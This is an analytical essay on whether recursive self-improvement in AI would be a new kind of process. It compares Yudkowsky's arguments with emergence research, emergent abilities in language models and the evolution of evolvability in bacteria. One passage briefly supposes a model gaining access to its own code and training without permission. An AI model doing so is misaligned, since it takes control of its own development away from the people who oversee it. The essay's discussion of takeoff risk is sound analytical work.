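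Natural selection does not favour a gene merely because it would speed up evolution a thousand generations later, which is a reason to expect changes to the process of improvement itself to be rare in biology, even when they would be valuable. An AI with foresight could accept a slow, resource-intensive rebuild because it expected to improve faster afterwards. To do this, it would have to predict the effects of its changes. If it made changes at random and kept those that scored well, it would be working more like selection. It is not obvious whether present programs work more like selection or more like an AI with foresight.

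Yudkowsky also expected foresight to reverse the order of development. Most of the human brain's complexity evolved before there was any general intelligence to help build it. The designers of an AI could aim for a crude general intelligence from the start, and the AI could then use it to help build the rest.

### Does a new structure mean a new speed?

Even if every level that does the optimising can be changed, progress need not be fast. Yudkowsky says that a weak AI would achieve nothing by trying to improve itself, and compares this to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. In a comment under another of his 2008 essays, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he added that most AIs would not take off. A process that uses its own output as input can stall "for a billion years" if that output is flat or bounded.

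The structure of a self-improvement process doesn't determine its speed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI can redesign every part of itself, but its first redesign makes it 10% more capable, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. No matter how many times it redesigns itself, it will never become more than about 21% more capable than it was at the start. Now suppose a team of people whose abilities never change improves a product by 5% a year. After a century, the product is about 130 times better. The AI's self-improvement is strong in Yudkowsky's sense and the team's is weak, even though the team makes much more progress.

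An important change to an improver also might not show up immediately as faster growth. The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in 2008, and a reader commenting on a reposting of Hanson's *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* suggested that the deeper a change goes, the longer its effects take to become visible.

Yudkowsky considered the possibility that each equal step of improvement would require exponentially more rewriting. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human lineage, and that each step towards human intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last.

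This evidence is weak because there is no agreed unit for measuring those steps, and because it comes from a single lineage, which had to succeed for anyone to be asking the question. The answer also relies on natural selection, a weakly self-improving process, to predict how a strongly self-improving one would behave. Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 against drawing such conclusions from human culture, because the thing doing the improving stayed constant. For the same reason, he said, nobody could infer that strong self-improvement would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later.

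In the 2008 essay he calls his case "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. It gives a reason not to extend past growth curves to a process whose improver keeps changing, but leaves both a takeoff and a stall possible. A summary of his *Recursive Self-Improvement*, from December 2008, makes the stronger claim that a process turned on itself should either level off or explode, and is extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human rate. Supporting such a specific prediction requires a model of growth, not just a difference in structure.

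### Three theses

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* complains that people often use "self-improving artificial intelligence" as "magic words" that explain everything. Part of the trouble is that the phrase can bundle together three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Recursive self-improvement has a different structure from earlier processes, because it can alter all of whatever does the improving.
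2. It has different dynamics, so that its progress over time would not follow the same pattern as evolution or culture.
3. It has a different place in history, because its arrival would begin a new era, as the origins of natural selection and human thought did.

The structural thesis could be true without the dynamic one, as with the AI that gains only 21%. The reverse is possible too. If a company ran a million copies of an AI researcher whose weights never changed, progress could speed up sharply even though the improver's design stayed the same.

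The historical thesis does not depend on a sudden takeoff either. AI that slowly took over invention from people, across several generations, could still end the period in which human minds did most of the designing. Yudkowsky expects AI to pass the human level because humans were merely the first species clever enough for rapid cultural growth. He argues that it would be a great coincidence if the limit for all minds lay exactly there. This is a reason to doubt that human intelligence is a maximum, but it does not show whether the AI that exceeds it would redesign itself or people would go on designing it.

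## Is recursive self-improvement a form of emergence?

"Emergence" can mean two things here. The first is an era, the time before anything made copies of itself, when stars and crystals formed but nothing evolved. The second is a relation between levels, in which a whole has patterns or behaviour that its parts lack. Recursive self-improvement doesn't belong to the era, because it builds on its own results. It may well be emergent in the second sense, but so are evolution and human thought, so calling it emergent doesn't settle whether it is a new kind of process.

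### Order before replicators

In *The replicators*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins explains order in lifeless things as "survival of the stable". Things that people name either last a long time, like the Matterhorn, or form often, like raindrops. Salt crystals tend to be cubes because that is a stable way for sodium and chlorine to pack together.

Yudkowsky gave a similar account in 2008. Before life, he wrote, the chance of seeing something depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass that longevity on to later stars. One kind of object could make another kind more likely, as when stars led to planets, and planets to pools of water where larger molecules could form. But no process took a successful design, varied it slightly and kept the best versions.

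Dawkins calls this sorting of stable from unstable forms the earliest form of natural selection. It doesn't count as natural selection under Lewontin's three conditions, because it lacks heredity.

Without heredity, every attempt starts afresh, which quickly becomes hopeless as designs get more complicated. The earlier example was a design with on-off switches, each with one right setting. If every attempt sets all the switches at random, each extra switch doubles the expected number of tries. If the process keeps each correct setting as it turns up, each extra switch adds only two tries on average.

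| Switches | Tries when starting afresh each time | Tries when keeping partial successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 40 |
| 40 | about a trillion | 80 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 200 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 2,000 |

Finding the right 100 settings by starting afresh on each try would take about 40 billion years at a trillion tries a second, nearly three times the age of the universe. The right-hand column again assumes that each correct setting helps by itself.

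Keeping partial successes also requires a way to store them. In Dawkins's account, which he admits is speculative, this storage began when a molecule that could act as a template formed by accident. Smaller molecules stuck to matching parts of it and joined into a new chain, and then the two chains split apart. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those errors made the copies better replicators.

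Yudkowsky illustrated the point with invented numbers. If the first replicator had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself, it would be ten billion times more common than chance alone would make it. He thought copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies, because each error produced a design close to one that already worked.

The copying also had to be fairly accurate, or later errors would soon have destroyed any improvement. Dawkins compares a molecule that makes a mistake in every tenth copy with one that makes a mistake in every hundredth. Suppose that molecules of both kinds last indefinitely and that each makes one copy per round. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the more accurate kind will outnumber the other by about ten to one after 50 rounds, not counting the faulty copies.

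Some lifeless processes are borderline cases. A river cuts a channel that guides the water that follows, so earlier flow affects later flow. But the river does not produce other rivers with similar channels, so the effect stays in one valley.

A self-improving AI is cumulative, since it keeps its changes and builds on them. Natural selection is cumulative too, so this meaning of emergence distinguishes recursive self-improvement from the formation of stars and crystals, but not from evolution.

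### Does calling something emergent explain anything?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that the usual definition, high-level behaviour that arises from many interacting low-level parts, covers everything larger than a quark. He objects to calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" as if that explained it, because someone who accepts this can't predict anything about minds that they couldn't predict before. He suggests deleting "emergent" from such sentences, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether anything changes. He accepts saying that something emerges from a specific model, as chemistry does from the physics of interacting atoms.

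*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares "emergent" with "recursive". Someone who learns that quicksort, a method of sorting lists, is recursive still can't write it, but has fewer kinds of program to consider. The post argues that calling consciousness emergent narrows the possibilities in the same way, because anyone who does so is predicting that no single neuron is conscious to any degree. Mass is not emergent, because an object's parts have mass too.

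A commenter objected that a mass of more than a kilogram would still be an emergent property of the brain. Another quoted Yudkowsky, who told his critics in 2009 that they all defend a useful meaning of "emergence", but a different one every time.

Yudkowsky is right about the loose use. Bedau's definition avoids the complaint because it excludes some things, such as a lone glider's path. Calling something weakly emergent in this sense therefore means claiming that there is no shortcut to finding out what will happen. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds the condition that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a much shorter description can capture them. Without this condition, a patternless jumble could count as emergent merely because nobody could predict it without a simulation.

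*Emergence Spirals*, a forum essay written 18 years after Yudkowsky's, defends the word differently. It reserves "emergent" for cases where friction disturbs a stable system, the system settles into a new stable state, and something new can then build on that state. Its examples include road networks, which made mass transport of food possible. The essay also argues that large-scale patterns deserve their own descriptions because very different parts can produce the same pattern. For example, slime moulds searching for food grow tube networks that can closely resemble the Tokyo rail system. One reader replied that giving a new concept the same name doesn't answer a complaint about how other people use the old one.

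The essay also suggests that design is itself emergent, since a designer's ideas arise from the activity of neurons, in a process comparable to evolution. Even if this is right, two emergent processes can work very differently. An engineer's plan for a bridge may emerge from neurons that have no plans themselves, but the engineer still has foresight, which natural selection lacks.

### Levels and loops

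Emergence and recursive self-improvement are therefore not rival descriptions, because one is a relation between levels and the other is a causal loop.

Neither recursive self-improvement nor weak emergence implies the other. The R pentomino is weakly emergent, but it improves nothing. The hypothetical AI whose gains halve with each redesign improves itself, but its final ability isn't weakly emergent, because anyone can calculate the limit without following each redesign.

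A single system can also have both. Bedau describes Norman Packard's computer model, in which simulated agents compete for resources on a grid. An agent's genes determine how it responds to its surroundings and can mutate when it reproduces. In one version, each agent also has a gene for its own mutation rate. Too little mutation leaves the population stuck with its existing strategies, while too much keeps replacing good strategies with random ones.

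Mutation rates in this version fell until most were between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the population became better at gathering resources. In one run, the experimenters scrambled all the agents' behavioural genes at step 333,333, leaving nothing worth preserving. Mutation rates rose sharply, then returned to their earlier level as the population recovered.

Bedau counts this pattern as weakly emergent because it can be discovered only by simulation. It is also a small example of a process improving the way it improves, since selection produces mutation rates that make later selection more effective. But the loop is very limited, because selection can adjust only one feature of how the agents vary, and the experimenters set the rate at which the mutation-rate gene mutates.

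If the course of an AI's self-improvement were weakly emergent, the only way to predict where it would lead would be to simulate it step by step. This need not be true of every design. A Gödel machine, which needs a proof before each rewrite, would be practical only if there were proofs shorter than a complete record of what the new program would do.

### Emergent abilities in language models

AI researchers also use "emergent" in a narrower sense. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that smaller language models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. This is closer to Chalmers's definition of "weak emergence" than to Bedau's, because Chalmers uses the term for what is unexpected.

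One example is adding three-digit numbers. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the middle one, so these results don't show how sudden the improvement was.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps may come from how researchers measure success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the objection by saying that accuracy can jump while the probabilities the model assigns to the right words improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten digits and only a perfect answer counts. If accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. *From Approximation to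 Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about any test with a pass mark, and adds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the measure and the prompt.

The choice of measure doesn't explain every sharp change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that researchers have also found sharp changes using smooth measures, and in models' internal representations during a single training run.

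Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026) looked for the cause of such changes in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They tested models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten training runs at each size, each with different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated string.

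Some runs at smaller sizes never learned to do this, but all ten at the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it sooner on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training. In the run the researchers examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's "attention", the mechanism that controls how much each earlier word or symbol affects what comes next. The researchers took the attention patterns of a small set of units from the copy saved just after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, which produced most of the improvement. This is better evidence of a real internal change than a jump in test scores alone, though the tasks were simple and the models were tiny compared with those that now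 write code.

Krakauer and colleagues go further and argue that a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The flow of water is emergent without any jump, because we can predict it from pressure and a few other large-scale quantities without tracking the molecules. A program may fail completely until a programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but this isn't emergence, because we don't need a new theory to explain it.

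They would reserve the word for models that form a simpler internal description of something and use it to perform a task. A possible example is OthelloGPT, a model that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to develop an internal picture of the board. They are cautious about this example because another study described that picture as a large collection of rules of thumb. They also point out that crystals get their order from simple parts following simple rules, while language models pick up a great deal of structure from their training text. If the text already contains the ability, "learned" may be a better word than "emergent".

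Their standard is useful for understanding models, but less useful for knowing whether an ability will arrive without warning. An ability could surprise a developer whether or not it came with a simpler internal description.

### Could the ability to do AI research appear unplanned?

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 argument by Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. The ability to do AI research could appear this way because research involves many steps that depend on one another. If a project has 100 steps and fails when any of them goes wrong, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only 0.6% of its projects. At 99% it would complete 37%, and at 99.9% it would complete 90%.

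Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here, since progress on the individual steps is smooth. But a laboratory that wants to hand over whole projects cares how many get finished, so the jump is real for its purposes. It could still predict the jump by measuring progress on the steps.

The jump might not need a new model. Suppose a scaffold lets the AI with 95% accuracy check each step and retry it once if it failed. If the AI detects every failure and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, its accuracy per step rises to 99.75% and it completes 78% of its projects. Developers who tested only the model could therefore badly underestimate what it would do with somebody else's scaffold.

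An ability can be unplanned because nobody intended it or because nobody predicted when it would arrive. If a developer trains models to write code and run experiments, an ability to do AI research is hardly unintended, but its timing could still be a surprise. If Baherwani and colleagues' results carry over to much larger models and harder skills, which is far from certain, one training run could produce a particular research skill while another of the same size does not.

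A model that was unexpectedly good at AI research could improve itself only if it had access to code and computing power, and if its results went into its own scaffold or weights, or into a successor. Developers normally control all of this. So the ability could appear without anyone planning it, but recursive self-improvement would not start until someone connected the model to its own development, or the model gained that access without permission.

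## Does natural selection improve itself too?

Natural selection changes some of the machinery it depends on, such as the enzymes that copy and repair DNA, and in a few cases these changes have made later evolution more effective.

Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that none of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection has a fixed form. The way an embryo develops affects which variants can appear, relationships with other species affect which variants succeed, and ways of reproducing affect what offspring inherit. All of these are partly products of earlier evolution. Watson and colleagues add that such changes might hinder later adaptation as easily as help it. So a changing improver shows strong self-improvement only if the changes make it better at finding useful designs.

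### Evolvability

In 1959 a researcher named Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by changing their code at random and keeping the better versions. This failed because almost every change scrambled what the program did. By 1992 John Koza had evolved programs that did well on complex tasks. His method swapped whole branches of a program's structure, so the pieces still made sense.

In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) use this contrast to show that variation and selection are not enough for adaptation. Some random changes must also be improvements, and how often that happens depends on how a change in the code or genes affects the resulting program or organism. They define evolvability as the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants, which can still arise at random. Similarly, monkeys at typewriters are very unlikely to produce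 a verse of Shakespeare, but they are far more likely to than monkeys with pencils, because typewriters at least produce letters.

Wagner and Altenberg also distinguish variation, the differences among individuals alive now, from variability, the tendency to produce differences. Variability is like solubility, which sugar has even when it is dry. Selection constantly uses up or spreads existing variation, but evolvability improves only if variability changes in a useful direction.

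It should help if each gene mainly affects one group of related traits, a feature called modularity. In 1995 Halder and colleagues switched on a single fruit-fly gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong tissues. The flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, with corneas and cells that responded to light. Suppose a mutation improves the eye but also affects nine other functions, with an even chance of harming each one. It would leave all nine unharmed only once in 512 cases. If the eye's genes affected little else, most improvements to the eye would be usable.

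Sexual recombination helps in another way. Suppose one animal has a mutation that improves its liver and another has one that improves its lungs. With sex, their descendants can inherit both mutations, whereas without it, one of the mutations would have to happen again in a descendant of the other animal.

The genetic code, which determines how cells translate DNA into protein, also affects evolvability. It has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 standard amino acids and a stop signal, so many single-letter mutations don't change the protein. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* notes that the code arose early in the history of life and now changes little. Nearly every protein depends on it, so changing the meaning of one word could damage thousands of proteins at once. The code may therefore be a product of evolution that has since become a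 protected level.

### The major transitions

The largest changes to the improver are what the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the major transitions in evolution. After such a transition, things that used to reproduce independently can reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Examples include the joining of separate molecules into chromosomes, and the origins of complex cells, multicellular organisms and insect colonies.

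When many-celled organisms evolved, natural selection gained a new unit to act on. A giraffe, for example, grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells have nearly identical genes, and competition among them gives selection little inherited difference to act on. Giraffes differ from one another in ways that their offspring inherit, so selection acts mostly on whole giraffes. Before there were many-celled organisms, selection could not favour a trait such as a longer neck.

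These transitions clearly changed how evolution works, but it is less clear why they happened. Watson and colleagues call it an open question whether some systematic pressure favours larger units or each transition was a separate accident.

### Bacteria that mutate faster

Researchers can observe smaller changes in the laboratory. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment follows 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, which examined bacteria from generation 50,000, reports that six of the 12 had become "hypermutable". Mutations had damaged their systems for correcting copying errors or removing damaged DNA letters, and their rate of single-letter mutations rose about 100-fold. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*,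 found that the populations also diverged in other kinds of mutation, such as small insertions and deletions.

A gene that damages DNA repair can spread by "hitchhiking" on the useful mutations it causes. If 1% of the bacteria in a population mutate 100 times as often as the rest, they produce about half of all new mutations, including about half of the useful ones. If one of their useful mutations takes over the population, the faulty repair gene spreads with it, because these bacteria do not mix their genes through sex.

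Most of the hypermutable lineages later evolved lower mutation rates. A higher rate also produces more harmful mutations, and useful mutations become rarer as a population adapts. The experiment's website, *The LTEE*, explains why the rate may fall in stages. A cell that halves its mutation rate avoids half the harm but still produces 50 times as many useful mutations as a cell that returns to the original rate. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports another experiment, in which researchers exposed *E. coli* to ethanol. Mutation rates fell quickly in periods when the researchers stopped raising the concentration.

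A higher mutation rate improves natural selection only crudely, because it supplies more variants without making each one more likely to help. It also didn't greatly change fitness in Lenski's populations. According to *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, the standard deviation of fitness among the populations between generations 40,000 and 60,000 was about 5%, or about 3% without the hypermutable ones.

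### Can evolution learn?

A change that made a larger share of variants useful would be more impressive. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of networks, including circuits made of logic gates, to see when modular designs appear. According to the summary in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, evolution usually produced tangled networks when the goal stayed the same. Even a network that began with separate modules soon lost them, because extra connections between modules improved its score.

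In simulations, modular networks evolved when the goal kept changing but always combined the same smaller tasks. For example, one goal might be to detect whether the first two of four inputs differ *and* the last two differ, and the next might replace "and" with "or". A circuit with a module for each pair has to change only the part that combines the two modules' outputs. The simulated networks rewired quickly when the goal changed.

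Evidence from nature is less clear. Parter and colleagues reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolisms, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned this link. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* points out that modularity can also be a side effect of another process, such as gene duplication. So the presence of modules in organisms doesn't show that selection favoured them for the evolvability they provide.

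Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue more generally, in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, that new results linking evolution to learning theory might explain how evolvability evolves. Learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning, explains how a system can do better in future by making small adjustments based on past results, and a system doesn't need a mind to learn in this sense.

Suppose an animal's ancestors lived through some periods that favoured long legs and others that favoured short ones, but none that favoured a mismatched pair. If separate genes control the left and right legs, a mutation to either gene gives the animal a limp. If the animal has evolved a gene that controls both, one mutation can produce matching legs of a length that none of its ancestors had. Past selection has then left the animal with a general feature, legs that match at any length, which also helps in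 new conditions.

The traditional objection is that natural selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that lie only in the future. If the benefits have already arrived, selecting for them is ordinary adaptation. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) replies that a machine-learning system faces the same apparent problem. It is trained only on past examples, but it can do well on new ones that share a pattern with them.

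They tested this with simulated organisms that had 100 genes and 100 traits. Some combinations of traits worked well together and others clashed, so evolution could easily get stuck at a design that any single change would make worse. When each gene controlled one trait, evolution never reached either of the two best designs from any of 1,000 random starting points. The researchers then let connections between the genes evolve, so that one gene could influence several traits. With a highly evolved set of connections, all 1,000 starting points led to one of the best designs.

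The connections evolved because they helped at the time. A mutation that linked two traits spread if those traits worked well together, much as a simple neural network strengthens the connection between two units that are often active together. Over time, mutations produced fewer clashing combinations, so evolution could avoid the mediocre designs where it used to get stuck.

This is a good answer to the claim that evolvability cannot improve, even in principle. But the organisms faced the same problem from new starting points, and the rules about which traits clashed stayed the same. If those rules had changed completely, the old connections could have been useless or harmful. Draghi and Wagner (2008) therefore treat the objection as an empirical question about how well past environments predict future ones.

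Some traits that are useful now also happen to make later evolution easier. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which a yellow fluorescent protein evolved under strong selection. The resulting variants folded better, which made them less vulnerable to mutations. When the researchers began selecting for a new colour, these variants evolved it more quickly.

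### Selection among lineages

Selection can also favour evolvability directly if whole lineages compete. A lineage that adapts quickly survives changes that wipe out slower lineages, and its descendants take their place. This doesn't require foresight, because the lineage replaces the others only after it has survived those changes.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tried this with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can evolve between two forms. One makes large amounts of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of its broth, while the other doesn't. They started each lineage with a mat-forming cell and gave it six days to produce a mutant of the other form. They used one mutant to start a new culture, which had three days to produce a mat-former again, and then the cycle repeated. If a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of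 a surviving lineage chosen at random.

The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. One group died out. In two others, the successful lineages had lost a DNA-repair gene, and mutation rates across the whole genome rose 300-fold and 350-fold. The remaining group went through 80 switches and evolved a single gene that mutated very easily, while the overall mutation rate stayed the same.

The cell makes the extra cellulose only when this gene is broken. The gene contains a stretch of seven DNA letters that the copying machinery sometimes duplicates by mistake. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and break the gene. Losing the extra copy repairs it. Gaining two more copies also repairs it, because the 21 extra letters divide evenly into groups of three.

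Repeated stretches make the copying machinery slip more often, so each extra copy makes the next change more likely. The researchers measured how often such slips occurred in this gene at several stages:

| Stage | Extra copies of the seven letters | Slips, compared with the original bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Original bacterium | 0 | 1 |
| Ancestor of all the final lineages | 0 | 3 times as many |
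| After the first duplication | 1 | about 450 times as many |
| Most copies seen in the main experiment | 5 | over 10,000 times as many |

As switches of this kind became common, the share of lineages that died out at each step fell from 26% to 10%. Cells with the first duplication were about five times more likely to survive the next switch than cells that had become mat-formers through any other mutation.

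The mutations that led to this gene were useful when they happened. Several increased the gene's activity, each time because the lineage needed to stop making cellulose. By the end, the gene was 30 times as active as in the original bacterium, which also made copying slips more frequent. Selection among cells favoured these mutations for their immediate effect, but selection also acted among lineages, favouring those whose past mutations had made switching easy.

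The experiment only partly answers the objection, because the researchers enforced the competition between lineages and kept repeating the same two challenges. Barnett and colleagues call the set-up contrived and think such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature. But they expect something similar in disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing to escape the immune system and often have easily mutated genes of this kind.

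Sex makes selection for evolvability harder. If a gene makes useful mutations more likely elsewhere in the genome, recombination soon separates it from the mutations it helped to produce. The statistical association between two freely recombining genes halves every generation, falling to about 0.1% of its initial value after ten. Wagner and Altenberg conclude that selection for faster adaptation works only without recombination. So sex, which greatly improved evolution, probably makes some further improvements less likely.

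The evolved switch stored a solution to an old problem, but it also had a wider benefit. When lineages stopped making cellulose by gaining or losing copies of the seven letters, 21% of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other switches. At least some of these mutations helped. In one lineage, two of them together raised the mat-forming cells' fitness by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways.

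### Rare, slow and unguided?

By Yudkowsky's definitions, the *Pseudomonas* experiment is a case of strong self-improvement. Genes are the content base, and changes to them made mutation, which is part of the improver, better at supplying what the lineage needed. His claim about *fully* recursive self-improvement still holds, because most of the evolutionary process stayed the same. But *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* goes too far when it describes natural selection as running in the background, unaltered by the evolution of species. Biology has partial analogues of recursive self-improvement, so the claim that it has no analogue is true only of the complete version.

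Yudkowsky could reply that the exceptions are rare, slow and unguided. The major transitions are rare, but smaller changes are not, given that half of Lenski's populations became hypermutable. He would be mostly right that the exceptions are slow. The *Pseudomonas* experiment took three years, even with a bacterium that reproduces quickly and a set-up designed to reward evolvability. In a simulation that Wagner and Altenberg describe, selection increased the supply of useful variation for one trait over about 4,000 generations, which would take about 100,000 years in a species with 25-year generations.

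These improvements also did not keep building on themselves, which supports his view. Each extra copy of the seven letters made further copies more likely, so the mutation rate could in principle have kept rising. But in the main experiment, every lineage that gained extra copies returned to a single copy from time to time. Barnett and colleagues think the cultures were large enough to produce the necessary mutants without an extreme mutation rate. When they made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only one day per switch, selection favoured greater evolvability, and lineages gained as many as 16 extra copies.

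The strongest part of the reply is that evolution is unguided. Even if evolution can learn in Watson and Szathmáry's sense, a bacterium can't work out how mutation operates and then plan a better way to mutate. The group that evolved the switch went through 548 mutations in 84 genes, and many of its lineages reached dead ends. A genetic engineer who knew how copying slips happen could have inserted the repeated letters directly.

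The size and speed of the changes are differences of degree. Planning is a difference of kind, but human engineers plan too. A geneticist who edits a DNA-repair gene to make bacteria evolve faster is already redesigning the improver on purpose.

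## Have human culture and science already been improving the improver?

Yudkowsky's case for a new kind of process assumes that the human brain stayed much the same while knowledge grew. Robin Hanson challenged this in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome human limits.

Yudkowsky suggested that a seed AI might reach a "Transcend Point", after which each gain in intelligence would let it improve its code enough to produce an equal or larger gain. Hanson asked what this prediction was based on, if not experience of how intelligence had grown in the past. He wrote that when a six-year-old calls someone smart, she means everything that person knows and can do. By that standard, people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago. Much of the gain lies in how societies are organised, but Hanson added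 that measured individual intelligence had also risen dramatically.

He thought this history gave reason to expect slow growth. Smarter creatures can make any given improvement more easily, but they will already have made the easiest ones. Big, easy gains are rare, so most growth comes from many small improvements, which spread through the world economy. When Hanson repeated the point about easy gains later that month, Yudkowsky welcomed it as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear".

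Yudkowsky's main answer was that the structure is different, because evolution optimised people in human history, while a seed AI would optimise itself. If people took control of their own genes, people and evolution would be optimising each other, but he thought even this would follow a very different course from a seed AI.

Two days later, Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Singularity* that this leaves out culture. Human genes had changed little in 50,000 years, but cultures had changed a great deal. Hanson called cultural evolution Lamarckian, meaning that people can pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. A culture can change itself by choosing to change what adults teach children. He wrote that this made cultures as "self-enhancing" as you like.

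Yudkowsky replied that evolution made people smarter, and smarter people produced more culture and larger populations, but their intelligence didn't speed up evolution or increase itself. He expressed the difference as an equation in which an AI's rate of progress depends on the progress it has already made, though he was almost certain that no AI would follow it exactly.

His chain would become a loop if culture, in turn, made people better at thinking.

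### Tools for making better tools

The two men resumed the argument ten years later in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. One of Yudkowsky's posts, "Surprised by Brains", is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans but have never seen an intelligence.

The believer predicts that creatures with language will build on each other's ideas and design complex machines within centuries. The sceptic has only seen evolution produce such designs over millions of years, and finds the prediction absurd. The sceptic adds that chimpanzees share 95% of these creatures' DNA, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer can't say exactly why they won't be. Even the believer's boldest guess is that in a billion years, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in a decade.

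The dialogue is a good warning against assuming that old trends will continue after a new optimiser arrives, but it can't show that AI will be another optimiser that breaks them. It also shows how much weak self-improvement can achieve, since the believer expects ideas to accumulate while brains stay the same.

In a comment on the post, Hanson argued that inventors have rarely kept a large lead, because inventions spread from person to person by imitation and conversation. The changes that made human brains special, by contrast, couldn't spread to chimpanzees, because the two species don't exchange genes. Yudkowsky answered that people couldn't install an AI's improved thinking methods in their own heads. That is true, but Hanson was also asking why those methods wouldn't spread to other AIs. If they did, a society of AIs would improve, rather than a single mind.

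Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to augment human intellect. His team would build tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

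Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools helped only with the visible part of thinking. Suppose a writer spends 100 hours on a report, including two hours retyping and correcting pages. A perfect word processor would save two hours, but someone who believed these tasks took 20 hours would expect ten times the benefit. The writer spends the other 98 hours finding ideas and arguments, and the brain does most of that work in ways people can't observe in themselves.

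Yudkowsky added that a small team gets nearly all its technology from outside. If the team produces 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. This calculation also supports Hanson's view that the wider society does most of the improving.

Yudkowsky wrote that inventing science "is not rewriting your neural circuitry". Whether culture can still make the brain better at its hidden work is partly a question for anthropology and neuroscience.

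### How deep does culture go?

In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. The men were experienced frontiersmen, but they soon ran out of food. They couldn't make the hooks, spears and canoes that the Cuna used every day, and they poisoned themselves with local plants and animals. Six had died by the time a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, uses the story to show that people's survival depends much more on what earlier generations learned than on individual brainpower.

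The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the term "cumulative culture" for the process in which each generation learns selectively from the one before, recombines and filters what it has learned, and passes on a larger stock of know-how. Nobody has to understand why the resulting practices work. For example, traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked people why they added the ash, they said it was just their custom.

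Henrich also argues that larger and better-connected populations, which he calls "collective brains", accumulate know-how faster. Suppose that one person in 1,000 makes a useful discovery in each generation, and that everyone who hears of it adopts it. An isolated band of 100 people gains one discovery every ten generations, on average. If 100 such bands keep in touch, each band gains ten discoveries per generation, 100 times as many as it would alone, even though no individual is any smarter.

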